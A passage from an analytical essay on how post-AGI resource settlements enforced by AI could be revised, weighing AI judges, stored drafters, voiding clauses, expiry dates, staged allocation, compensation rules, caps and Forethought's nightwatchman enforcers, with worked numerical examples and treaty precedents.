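The ruling implies that even a huge surprise would not by itself justify changing a settlement's terms. Suppose B's half of the galaxies held 40 times as much usable energy as anyone expected, roughly the factor by which Buck's gift outgrew her estimate. A judge who followed the Marin court would leave it all with B, because B could still use it.

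### What would the parties have agreed to?

An AI judge could have broader powers than these courts, but the founders would need to tell it what counts as a correction. One standard is what the original parties would have agreed to if they had known, which is the question people asked about Buck.

This works well for the mistaken ban on solar collectors, which A and B would not have written if they had known the collectors were safe. It also works for the survey that accidentally gave A 70 units and B 30, since both wanted an even split when they signed. The judge needs only evidence of what A wanted at signing, so A doesn't have to consent to the correction now.

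The standard is much less reliable when the parties were sharing a risk. Suppose that after the United States and China agree to their even split of 10,000 units, better evidence puts America's chance of winning everything at 95%. The judge could imagine a new negotiation in which each power receives the least it would accept plus half of what remains. The result depends on what the judge assumes the negotiators know.

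| What the negotiators know | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Only what they knew at signing | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| The United States had a 95% chance of winning | 8,154 | 1,846 |
| The United States would have won | 10,000 | 1 |

In the last row, the United States would have refused any deal. A judge who supplied every fact would therefore remove the insurance, so the founders would have to bar the judge from supplying whatever they had knowingly left open.

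The standard also gives outsiders little protection. The congressmen who voted for the Corwin Amendment knowingly protected slavery. More facts would not have changed the minds of those who didn't care about enslaved people. The judge could imagine them with better values, but then the judge's own moral views would decide the case, and the congressmen's consent would not help justify the result.

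Decision theory offers a way to decide which new information should count. An "updateless" agent sticks to the plan it would have chosen before it learned how things turned out, so it pays when it loses a bet. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk have proposed "open-minded updatelessness" for agents that overlooked some possibilities when they made the plan. Such an agent still pays when it loses, but if it discovers a possibility it had never considered, it works out what plan it would have chosen at the start had it been aware of that possibility. A judge who followed this principle would ignore the news that America had pulled ahead, but would reconsider the meaning of "person" when somebody first copied a mind.

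Martín Soto, who has written about updateless agents, objects that others can exploit this openness to new considerations. For example, A and B might settle on 50 units each before either has imagined a weapon that can ruin a star from far away. B then invents one and tells the judge. If both had known at the start that B could make such a weapon, A might have accepted 40 units to be safe from it. A judge who asks what they would have agreed to then gives B another 10 units, even though B never made a threat.

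The judge could refuse to consider any possibility that a party had brought about for its own advantage. This would take away B's reward for inventing the weapon, but the judge would have to work out why B invented it. B might have a good answer, such as wanting to deflect a passing star. Somebody else might discover the weapon, and a judge who had promised never to think about it could not help A.

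### Asking the drafters

*AGI and Lock-in* describes a way to ask the drafters directly, and compares it with writing. The people who wrote the Bible had far more influence on later generations than people who lived before writing did, but they didn't record enough for us to know what they would have thought about dilemmas that new technology has created. If people learn to run a copy of a human brain on a computer, an institution could store the drafters' minds and consult them. Otherwise, it could store an AI that had questioned the drafters at length about difficult cases and kept enough data about them to predict their answers.

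Resetting the stored mind for each case would stop it from drifting between cases. It could still change its views within a case, because a mind stored in the distant past would have to learn a lot about the modern world before ruling. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest ways to tell whether learning has turned into drift. One is to give an accurate summary of the informed judge's reasoning to a copy that has learned less. If that copy is confident that the ruling breaks a rule it never wanted broken, something has probably gone wrong. Another is to check whether the ruling depends on the order in which the judge heard the arguments.

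The paper suggests that when these checks fail, a cautious institution could choose an option that is not the best but is certainly not a catastrophe. For a division of resources, that might mean leaving the old shares in place. But the old shares may be the mistake, and keeping them would then favour whichever party gains from that mistake.

Another difficulty is that the preserved negotiators were on opposite sides. The copy of an American negotiator would presumably still want America to do well, and the copy of a Chinese negotiator would want the same for China. If both copies had to agree to a correction, the settlement would again require unanimity, and copies of dead negotiators would hold the vetoes.

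The enforcer could avoid this in simple cases by hiding the parties' names. It could tell the copies that a surveying error had given one party 70 units and the other 30, and ask what should happen. That wouldn't work when the facts revealed which party would benefit. If the question was whether copied minds count as persons, and America had been ahead in brain scanning when the copies went into storage, both negotiators would know which answer favoured their side.

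A drafter who wakes up and says copies get no share might be making a new law rather than interpreting the old one, because nobody who signed before copying was possible had decided the question. This may still be better than leaving the choice to whoever is strongest at the time. But the living would have to obey people who had never seen their world and would not bear the consequences.

The arrangement might also wrong the judges themselves. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that repeatedly resetting human minds would have severe ethical problems, and that AI systems could matter morally too. If an institution woke a drafter for a day's work, erased her memory of it, and repeated this for a million years, it might break the settlement's own ban on slavery.

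### A clause that voids the deal

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* proposes a clause that would void a deal if an agreed future AI model decides that the deal was poorly conceived, and calls this an "easy win". It also gives two reasons why it might work to void deals on broader grounds than courts now allow. People may become much wiser during an intelligence explosion and could apply what they learn to earlier deals, and AI could help judges weigh claims fairly.

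The paper describes a similar arbiter in more detail for bets on moral questions. Two people choose a model, perhaps one that doesn't exist yet, from a developer they both roughly trust. They agree in advance on the question's wording and the date for asking it, and they can require the model to pass tests of fairness, openness and rigour. The model then rules for one of them or cancels the bet. The paper gives three reasons for using an AI arbiter: it has no personal ties to either side, people may be able to examine its biases more easily than a human's, and it can build a reputation by answering many similar questions.

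The clause suits a private bet well, because cancelling the bet gives each person their stake back. The clause is voluntary by default, and the paper concedes that this doesn't help the people most likely to make a disastrous deal, since they may never ask for one. Governments could require such clauses in certain kinds of deal.

It suits a division between great powers much less well. If the United States has a 95% chance of winning a fight and nothing replaces the voided settlement, it does better without the deal, while China will probably lose almost everything. American lawyers would therefore have a strong incentive to show that the deal was poorly conceived, and any real mistake in it would help them. China would have to defend the whole settlement, including terms it knew were wrong.

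The founders could reduce this danger by letting the model cancel only a single term, with a replacement written in advance. If the survey of A's territory proved wrong, for example, the parties would return to an even split, and the enforcer would keep the peace throughout. But this works only if the founders foresaw the kind of mistake, and it leaves the model doing little more than checking a measurement.

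### Would an AI judge look past the words?

All of these standards require a judge that can put the purpose of a term ahead of its wording. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran studied a related tendency by giving OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The experiment varied whether the lower court's ruling fitted precedent and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic.

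Sympathy influenced the federal judges, while precedent had little effect on them. GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent and not to sympathy, as law students had in the same experiment. Posner and Saran reworded its instructions to make it decide more like the judges, but this didn't work. They concluded that the model was a formalist, meaning a judge who sticks closely to legal rules.

Rival powers might prefer a judge that follows precedent to one that favours the more sympathetic party. But following precedent is not the same as following the letter of a rule against its purpose, so the experiment provides little direct evidence about how an AI would judge a settlement. GPT-4o is also far less capable than today's models. A more useful test would give a model a rule, a clear statement of its purpose and a case in which the two conflict. It would also vary which party gains from following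 the purpose, because a judge who departs from the wording only when this helps one side is worse than one who always follows the wording.

### Controlling what the judge sees

Spain and Portugal brought rival maps to their talks over the Moluccas. Parties to an AI-enforced settlement would have much more to gain by misleading a judge, and far better ways to do it. They could do it without lying. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that a complex situation can be summarised in many ways, and that different summaries may lead to different rulings.

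For any difficult decision, the paper suggests briefing several copies of the judge in different ways. This should expose most tricks that depend on emphasis, but not a false survey if A owned the only instruments in its territory, because every copy would receive the same false numbers.

The best answer is for the judge to collect its own evidence. An enforcer that can stop any party from building secret weapons must already see a great deal, so it could probably measure a star as well. The judge could also assume the worst about anything a party refused to show it. Evidence about the past is harder to protect, because a party might spend centuries altering the archives if a ruling depends on what the drafters meant.

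Some effort to influence the judge is unavoidable, and it wastes resources even when it fails. In the Buck case, the Los Angeles Times expected the lawyers to cost more than $10 million, about as much as Buck had thought she was leaving in her will.

### When the standard is wrong

A judge can apply a standard perfectly and still get a bad result. If the founders told it to ask only what the parties would have wanted, it would ignore outsiders for as long as the settlement lasted. The founders could let the judge revise the standard too, but it would need another standard to guide the revision, and that one might also be wrong.

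*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that a good institution might resist every change except those from a few sources that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. A judge could use several standards in a similar way. Suppose it tests a change by asking what the parties would have agreed to, what the stored drafters say, and whether a future model would classify the term as ill-conceived. Suppose also that each test has an 80% chance of approving a good change and a 10% chance of approving a bad one, with independent errors.

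| Tests that must approve | Good changes that pass | Bad changes that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One test used alone | 80% | 10% |
| Any two of three | 90% | 3% |
| All three | 51% | 0.1% |

Requiring two of the three tests to agree is better on both counts than using any single test. This is the best reply to the worry about a mistaken standard, but it depends on the tests making independent errors. All three start from what the signatories wanted or whether they reasoned well, so they could easily all miss the same harm to someone who never signed. The founders would do better to include at least one test that considers everyone the term affects.

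### A flaw that everyone shares

Wei Dai gives an example in which even a careful judge fails. A civilisation has permanently committed itself to producing as much pleasure as possible, which it does by making hedonium, an imagined material designed for that purpose. An AI then finds a convincing argument that a new design would produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument is convincing only because of a flaw in the AI's reasoning, and the new design produces something other than pleasure. The flaw is widespread in that civilisation, so the other AIs that check the argument are convinced too.

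Consulting more copies of the judge would not help. Suppose each copy has a 20% chance of accepting a bad argument. If their errors are independent, a majority of 11 copies will accept it only about 1% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the chance is still 20%, however many copies the judge consults. Consulting the stored drafters might not help either, because a settlement's founders would probably have used related AI systems to build the judge and to advise on the terms.

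A civilisation could try to avoid the danger by fixing one design of hedonium forever, but Dai pointed out that the original design might be flawed. It could also stop its AI systems from considering such arguments. A co-author of *AGI and Lock-in* described how this might work, though he or she thought it seemed like a bad idea: most systems would do narrow jobs, a few would work on technology and none would do anything resembling philosophy. Dai also doubted that anyone could separate technology from philosophy, because people often have to answer philosophical questions before they can use a new technology safely. For example, a settlement that banned philosophy could not decide what to do about copied minds.

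The author's main reply was more hopeful. A civilisation that wants to keep thinking can repeat its reasoning under many conditions and have many different people and AI systems review each argument. With unlimited time and a real willingness to change their minds, people would probably not stay stuck on a mistake forever. The author was more pessimistic about civilisations strongly attached to their current views.

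That reply is reasonable for a society that can reverse its decisions. A judge in a settlement may approve something that nobody can undo, such as turning a galaxy into a useless material. Before making such a change everywhere, it could try the new design on one planet and wait a thousand years. But a trial reveals the error only if somebody can recognise it, and in Dai's example the flaw that caused the error might also affect how the judge interprets the results. Judges built on very different principles would offer more protection than any number of copies of one judge, if the founders knew how to build them.

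### Bargaining over the judge

A and B would each want to choose the judge of their 20 disputed units. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* accepts that the parties would have to negotiate which model to use and how to word the question, but argues that two parties can often agree on a fair procedure while neither knows which of them it will favour. Spain and Portugal might have accepted the same astronomer in 1494, when neither was thinking about the Moluccas, but by 1524 each wanted its own.

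The parties would find it harder to stay ignorant of how an AI judge would rule than of how a human one would. Founders would want to test a candidate on thousands of invented disputes, because appointing it untested would be reckless. From the same tests, A and B would learn how it tended to rule on the questions that mattered most to each of them. If one model usually counted copied minds as persons and another didn't, the power that was ahead in brain scanning would insist on the first. Choosing a model that doesn't exist yet would keep the parties ignorant for longer, but they would then have to trust whoever built it, and each would try to influence the builder.

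The parties could each reject some candidates and then draw lots among the rest. If two candidates remain, and one would award the 20 units to A and the other would award them to B, each party could expect 10 on average. Parties that dislike risk would do better to write a 10/10 split into the settlement. But they can do that only for disputes they foresee, and they would be appointing a judge mainly to handle disputes they can't foresee.

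## Can expiry dates, limited scope or compensation make revision safe?

A and B would have less reason to fight over the choice of judge if a ruling could move only 2 units instead of 20. Founders who don't fully trust any judge or voting rule could therefore limit how much anyone can gain or lose from a revision. For example, they could divide only part of the resources at first, or make whoever gains from a change compensate whoever loses.

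### Review dates and expiry dates

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* suggests a first deal that covers only the resources likely to be useful within about 20 years. The parties would commit to negotiating over the rest near the end of that period. This would reduce how much they risk on early guesses, including guesses about what their successors will value. The paper's precedent is the Antarctic Treaty, whose signatories allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because they couldn't yet tell what the continent's resources would be worth to them.

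Twelve governments signed *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959), which came into force in June 1961. Under the text printed in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1975), any country with a vote at the treaty's regular meetings could call a review conference after the treaty had been in force for 30 years. None did, and its terms stayed in force after 1991.

The treaty also gave countries less reason to rush into Antarctica before the review date. Seven countries had already claimed parts of the continent. Under Article IV, reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The Antarctic Treaty*, countries cannot make new claims, and nothing they do while the treaty is in force can support a claim. A country that built ten stations in 1990 would therefore have had no stronger claim in 1991. Countries still had some reason to rush, because newcomers earn a vote by doing substantial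 research on the continent. About a dozen qualified during the 1980s, while the members were negotiating rules for mining.

A settlement could copy Article IV, but a rule about legal title would not stop rivals from gaining strength. As the earlier arms race calculation showed, they will arm before a reopening date if no terms apply until they reach a new deal. A later environmental protocol to *The Antarctic Treaty* avoids such a gap in terms by keeping its mining ban in place through any review, unless binding mining rules are already in force. If the parties adopt an amendment to the ban and it has not taken effect within three years, any of them can give notice and leave the protocol two years later.

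That right to leave puts pressure on countries that might otherwise block a change, but an enforcer that nobody can remove would take that right away. A review date would then do little more than make the parties meet. Meeting could still help them notice a wasteful term, such as the ban on solar collectors, but A would keep vetoing any correction to its 70/30 advantage. An expiry date would end A's veto by reopening the whole division to negotiation, including the parts that were right.

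Expiry also can't reverse everything that happened under a bad term. A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A*, the post that announced the scenario, argues that uncertainty favours plans people can amend later. They object to the scenario's proposal to make all AI research transparent, because nobody could make the results secret again. A 20-year limit on that proposal would change very little.

A short term may also lead to permanent power. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, imagines a world government that secures its power for ten years, uses those years to secure another 20, and uses those to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the government had a 10% chance of losing power in every term, it would have only a 12% chance of surviving 20 terms. But if that chance started at 10% and halved with each term, the government would have about an 81% chance of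 lasting forever.

MacAskill hopes careful thought could build up in the same way. Representatives of every country might have a month to write a constitution for a world with AGI. If they needed longer, they could adopt a temporary one for a year and then decide again. A commenter replied that this could equally describe a world sliding into lock-in, first for a month and then for a year. The outcome probably depends on whether the people in charge can use each period to influence who decides next. An enforcer could make temporary terms end on time, but it couldn't stop a party from using its initial share to gain bargaining power.

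### Dividing a little at a time

The parties could also leave most of the resources undivided. The space supplement to *AI 2040* suggests distributing 10% now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium, and so on. A critic of that scenario suggested using distance instead. People would allocate everything within 1,000 light years now, and a future competition or civic process would assign each further shell of 1,000 light years. The first sphere holds perhaps ten million stars, so this plan would commit only a tiny fraction of the total at the start.

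Handing out resources in stages makes a lopsided term much easier to correct. Suppose A and B divide 100 units over ten rounds, and a surveying error gives A 7 of the 10 units in each round instead of 5. Somebody finds the error after two rounds, when A has 14 units and B has 6. If B receives 9 of the 10 units in the third round, both have 15, and A never has to give anything back. If they had divided everything at once, A would already hold 70 units and would have to return 20 to make the shares equal.

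A might refuse to accept a smaller share of the third round, and it could wait longer than B because it has more to live on. The founders would need a default that applies without A's consent, such as an order to compensate for past errors out of later rounds. Somebody would still have to verify the error.

Later rounds could also include people the founders left out, such as copied minds or new generations. But anyone who expects copies to be included has a reason to make more of them before each round, which is why the critic wanted a rule about clones.

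How later rounds are divided matters more than when they happen. If the parties compete for them, an early lead can grow. Suppose two parties divide 100 units in ten equal rounds. A gets 6 of the first 10 units, and each later round is split in proportion to the square of what each party holds, so a party with twice as much gets four times as much. A ends up with about 84 units. The supplement itself warns that people will compete for position during an intelligence explosion if they expect bargaining power to decide the division. Equal shares in each round would remove that motive, but the founders would have to fix the equal split in advance, and it could also be a mistake.

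The parties also can't wait indefinitely. If the gaps in the *AI 2040* plan kept growing tenfold, the last 10% would come after ten billion years. By then, ships leaving Earth could no longer reach most of the galaxies they could reach today.

### Changes that take effect later

The Twenty-seventh Amendment to the US Constitution delays any change in the pay of members of Congress until after the next election to the House of Representatives, so some members who vote for a raise will have left before it takes effect. A settlement could use a much longer delay, so that nobody voting on a change could tell whom it would favour.

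The idea has a basis in political philosophy. John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that if people maximise their expected utility and don't know which position in society they will occupy, they will all prefer the arrangement with the highest weighted sum of everyone's utility. John Rawls thought they would instead choose the arrangement best for the worst-off. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* compares deals before an intelligence explosion to such choices, although the parties already know something about their prospects. A delay could restore some of that ignorance after they have signed.

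Suppose an amendment would take 20 units from whichever party is behind in brain scanning and give them to the leader. Party A leads now, and the lead has a 20% chance of changing hands each century.

| Delay | Chance that A is in the lead | A's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 20 |
| 1 century | 80% | 12 |
| 5 centuries | 54% | 1.6 |
| 10 centuries | 50.3% | 0.1 |

A has a strong reason to support this amendment if it takes effect immediately, but almost none if it takes effect in 500 years. A 500-year delay keeps a mistake in place for only 0.05% of a million-year settlement, but that is still far too long if someone is starving because of it.

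Some advantages last however long a revision is delayed, though. Correcting the survey that gave A 70 units would always help B, so A would always oppose it. An enforcer that keeps shares fixed also makes it easier to predict who will be rich in 500 years. Delay works best for questions such as whether copies count as persons, as long as nobody knows who will have the most copies.

The voters might also be careless, since most of the consequences would fall on people who don't exist yet. If the parties could cancel an amendment just before it took effect, they would know by then whom it favoured, so the founders would have to delay cancellations for as long as amendments.

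### Paying the loser

Requiring A's consent protects A from a bad change, but it also lets A refuse a good one. The legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed described an alternative in a 1972 article. Under what they called a property rule, nobody can take something without the owner's consent, so the owner can name the price. Under a liability rule, anyone can take it by paying a price that a court or another public body sets. Governments use a liability rule when they buy land for a road from an unwilling owner.

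A settlement could let B change a term over A's objection if B fully compensated A for its loss. In the earlier example of the orbit near A's territory, where A's loss and B's gain could each be anywhere from 0 to 20 units, the result depends on what the enforcer knows about A's loss.

| How the price is set | Share of the possible gains |
|---|---|
| A and B bargain, and both must consent | 84% |
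| The enforcer always charges 10, A's average loss | 75% |
| The enforcer charges 5 or 15, knowing only whether A's loss is below or above 10 | 94% |
| The enforcer charges A's exact loss | 100% |

With a fixed price of 10, B buys whenever it would gain more than 10, and one time in eight it buys a change that harms A more than it benefits B. Even a rough measurement of A's loss makes the liability rule better than bargaining. An enforcer that can already monitor industry and new weapons could probably estimate the value of most orbits.

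Compensation would have more trouble with things that people value for their own sake. Suppose A's people treasure a moon, and losing it would be as bad for them as losing 20 units. An enforcer that counts only the ore might price the moon at 5. If B could make 8 units by mining it, B would pay A 5 and keep 3, while A would be 15 units worse off. Whoever sets the prices could impose such losses on A repeatedly, so the parties would fight over who sets them, as they would over the choice of judge.

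A could instead name its own price and pay a yearly fee proportional to it. Naming a high price would raise the fee, and naming a low one would risk selling at a loss. However, only a rich party could afford to protect everything it cared about.

Compensation still can't correct a lopsided term, and outsiders who own nothing can't buy a correction. But the founders could give outsiders a right to compensation for harm. In the earlier example, a third group loses 30 units under the settlement, and A and B would lose 5 units each by ending the harm. If A and B each had to pay the third group 15 units, they would end the harm themselves.

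Calabresi and Melamed also described rules of inalienability, which forbid a sale even when both sides want it. The usual example is selling oneself into slavery. The critic of *AI 2040* wants such a rule for people's shares of space, so that nobody can sell a share cheaply, as Russians did with their vouchers. A settlement with a liability rule would need similar limits, or a party could buy up the others' votes.

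### Caps and adjustable thresholds

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* suggests limiting how much anyone can stake in early deals, perhaps to 10% of their eventual claim on future resources. The founders could limit amendments in the same way, so that no party ever loses more than 10% of its original share. The cap would have to cover all amendments together, because 14 amendments that each took 5% of what remained would together take more than half of a party's share.

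A cap blocks some corrections as well. A's mistaken 70 units could fall only to 63, which would leave B with 37. But the cap wouldn't prevent lifting the ban on solar collectors, because that takes nothing from anybody. Honest mistakes are just as common under a low cap, but a party that can gain only 5 units has much less reason to bribe voters or fake a survey.

Two draft treaties on superintelligence instead limit which subjects can be revised. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would ban any AI training run that uses more than 10²⁴ operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the same limit. Both drafts allow the limit to change later, because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous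 and because better algorithms get more out of the same computation. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, a run of 10²⁴ operations three years from now would achieve as much as a run 27 times larger today.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* puts a new international agency in charge of such changes. Its technical staff propose them, and a 15-member council can approve them by majority vote. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough to approve a change. In an emergency the agency's director can change a limit immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. This expiry doesn't set off a race, because the parties return to the existing terms.

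Every member state must accept changes to the treaty's purposes or voting rules. If the council recommends such a change, it passes unless a state rejects it within 90 days. This rule partly solves the problem of a party that dies out without a successor, since its silence would count as consent.

Scher and colleagues would start with a council of only the United States and China, because they think an agreement is most flexible when few parties have to approve changes. Other countries could join the council later, but until then they would live under limits that two rivals set.

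Even a technical limit can favour one side. If American companies needed runs of 8 × 10²³ operations to make progress and Chinese companies needed only 2 × 10²³, six council members could lower the limit to 5 × 10²³ and stop only the Americans. They could sincerely say that a lower limit was safer. The founders of a settlement could limit how far each number may move, but a party could still do damage within that range. The founders should probably keep the units used to divide resources out of the technical annexes, since a change from energy to galaxies could shift almost everything from one party to another.

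### The nightwatchman's short code

Forethought would give its nightwatchmen one short code for every star system: respect property rights, don't destroy the universe and don't create astronomical suffering. It worries that one reckless colony could harm all the others, for example by triggering false vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy every particle in its path. The inhabitants of each star system would govern themselves on most other matters, so a bad local law would affect only them.

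A short code leaves fewer places for a mistake, but its terms can still cover a great deal. "Property rights" could include the entire division of the galaxies, and the scope of a ban on suffering depends on which minds can suffer. Rivals may also demand exceptions before they sign, and an enforcer that nobody could remove would protect those exceptions too. In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, Neyman accepts that China might join only if the enforcer left it free to invade Taiwan.

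Forethought wants the nightwatchmen to accept updates from legitimate authorities. Its examples are a vote by everyone to add a prohibition and the discovery of a new way to destroy the universe, which all the nightwatchmen would need to know how to look for. A claimed discovery could be abused, although it seems less open to abuse than a vote because others can check the evidence. A could invent a danger in a power source that only B uses, and nobody would want to test the claim by an experiment that might destroy the universe.

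Forethought admits that the code could be too hard or too easy to update, and that rogue actors could find a way around the wording of a code that is too minimal. The founders could vary the difficulty of updating it by subject, just as Forethought suggests lax surveillance for people who avoid taxes and extremely strict surveillance for vacuum decay. For example, they could make it easy to add a new method of destroying the universe to the list and almost impossible to remove one.

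One false update could corrupt every nightwatchman it reached. If the nightwatchmen had different designs, some might reject the update, but Forethought points out that each additional design could also have a flaw that lets a star system go rogue. If each design had an independent 1% chance of such a flaw, the chance that at least one of ten designs had one would be almost 10%.

The nightwatchmen could eventually switch themselves off. Forethought suggests they wait until people have settled every star system they can reach, and ideally until the galaxies have drifted too far apart to affect each other. That drift would take on the order of 150 billion years on the standard model of cosmology. A disaster in one galaxy could then no longer spread to the others, but rivals within the same galaxy could still fight, so they would have a reason to arm before the nightwatchmen switched off.

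Forethought argues that most lives might come after the switch-off, so only a small fraction of people would ever live under heavy surveillance. But it also concedes that switching off would leave nobody to prevent astronomical suffering, and if most people do live after the switch-off, most victims of such suffering would be among them.

### Updates that arrive too late

No update can travel faster than light, and a message from Earth takes about 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy. If voters on Earth banned a practice, people in Andromeda could continue it until the ban reached their nightwatchman. A warning about vacuum decay could be useless, because if somebody in Andromeda discovered how to trigger it and did so at once, the destruction would arrive just behind the warning. The founders could give each update a starting date late enough for every enforcer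 to receive it, but the nearest enforcers would have to wait as long as the farthest.

Some enforcers would never receive it. A signal from Earth can reach only galaxies that are now within about 16.5 billion light years. The same limit applies to the total distance of a round trip, so if a probe travels out at almost the speed of light and sends a report home, the report arrives only if the galaxy is now within half that distance. These are (1/2)³, or one-eighth, of the galaxies within reach.

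Settlers must travel to a galaxy, send their votes to Earth and receive the result, so voting requires crossing the distance three times. This works only within a third of the farthest distance settlers can reach, a region that contains (1/3)³, or 1/27, of the reachable galaxies. Of the 20 billion galaxies within reach, settlers in about 740 million could take part in even one vote.

S. Jay Olson's *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) concerns this kind of barrier. *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* concludes that if dark energy is constant, the part of the universe that anyone can observe will keep shrinking. It describes the possibility that strong gravitational effects might let information cross these boundaries as far more speculative. The limits would loosen if dark energy is weakening, and there are hints of this in recent measurements.

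People on Earth could send updates to a galaxy 13 billion light years away for nearly four billion years, but no complaint or vote from people who had settled there could ever reach Earth. The nightwatchmen could let distant settlers revise their own copies of the code, but the copies would then diverge, which a universal code was supposed to prevent. Forethought's suggestion to delay departures until people have thought carefully about the code therefore makes sense, especially since waiting would put few galaxies out of reach.

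### When is a clause worth having?

A revision clause is worth having if it prevents more expected loss than it causes. The expected loss it prevents is the chance of a mistake, times the chance that the clause corrects it, times the loss the mistake would cause. The expected loss it causes is the chance of capture times the loss from capture, plus whatever the parties spend fighting over the clause.

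Suppose A and B hold 50 units each, and there is a 20% chance that a wasteful term is depriving each of them of 10 more. A revision clause would correct the term 80% of the time, which saves each party 0.2 × 0.8 × 10 = 1.6 units on average. There is also a 25% chance that one party uses the clause to take 20 units from the other. Neither knows who would win, so in that case each faces an even gamble between 70 units and 30. With the logarithmic utility from the original American and Chinese example, that gamble is worth a guaranteed 45.8 units, a loss of 4.2. If each party also spends 1 unit on the fight, it loses 0.25 × 4.2 + 1, or about 2 units, because of the clause. That is more than the 1.6 units the clause saves, so both parties are better off without it.

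If amendments can transfer at most 5 units, the gamble is between 55 and 45, and its risk is equivalent to a loss of only 0.25 units for each party. If the smaller prize also cuts the chance of capture to 10% and spending on the fight to 0.25 units, the clause loses about 0.3 units. It still saves 1.6 units, because lifting a wasteful ban requires no transfer.

The parties may disagree about the result. A party without diminishing returns doesn't mind an even gamble, so it would count only the 1 unit spent on the fight and accept even the uncapped clause. A weak party that expects to be the victim would count a loss of 0.25 × 20 + 1 = 6 units. If the parties leave out the harm a mistake does to outsiders, they may reject a clause that would have prevented most of the harm.

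The chance of capture also grows with time. A risk of 1% per century adds up to about 10% over 1,000 years, 63% over 10,000 years and more than 99.99% over 100,000 years. A party that achieved capture could abolish the clause and let the enforcer protect its gains. Over such periods, a lifetime cap that amendments can't change is more reliable than a low chance of capture per century, because the cap limits the loss even when capture is almost certain.

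| Design | What it corrects best | What it leaves uncorrected | What a party could gain by abusing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry, with no terms until a new deal | Any kind of mistake, if the parties can agree again | Harm that nobody can undo | Most of the division, if it is stronger on the date |
| Review date, with the old terms as the default | Wasteful terms that the parties had overlooked | Lopsided terms | Concessions in return for its consent |
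| Allocation in stages | Lopsided terms, and the exclusion of people who came later | Errors that nobody finds until the last rounds | More of each later round, by growing or copying itself first |
| Delayed effect | Unclear concepts, if nobody can predict who will benefit | Urgent harm and lopsided terms | Little, unless its advantage outlasts the delay |
| Compensation at a set price | Restrictions that cost one party more than they protect another | Lopsided terms, and harm to outsiders with no right to payment | The difference between the price and the owner's real loss |
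| Lifetime cap on transfers | Wasteful terms and small lopsided errors | Large lopsided errors | No more than the cap |
| Fixed purposes with adjustable thresholds | Measurements and limits that go out of date | Mistaken purposes | A limit that hurts only its rivals |
| Short code with updates | Failure to guard against newly discovered dangers | Mistakes in places that updates can't reach | A ban on something only its rivals use, or control of many enforcers |
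| Eventual switch-off | A harmful code, but only after billions of years | All the harm before that date | Freedom to attack its neighbours in the same galaxy |
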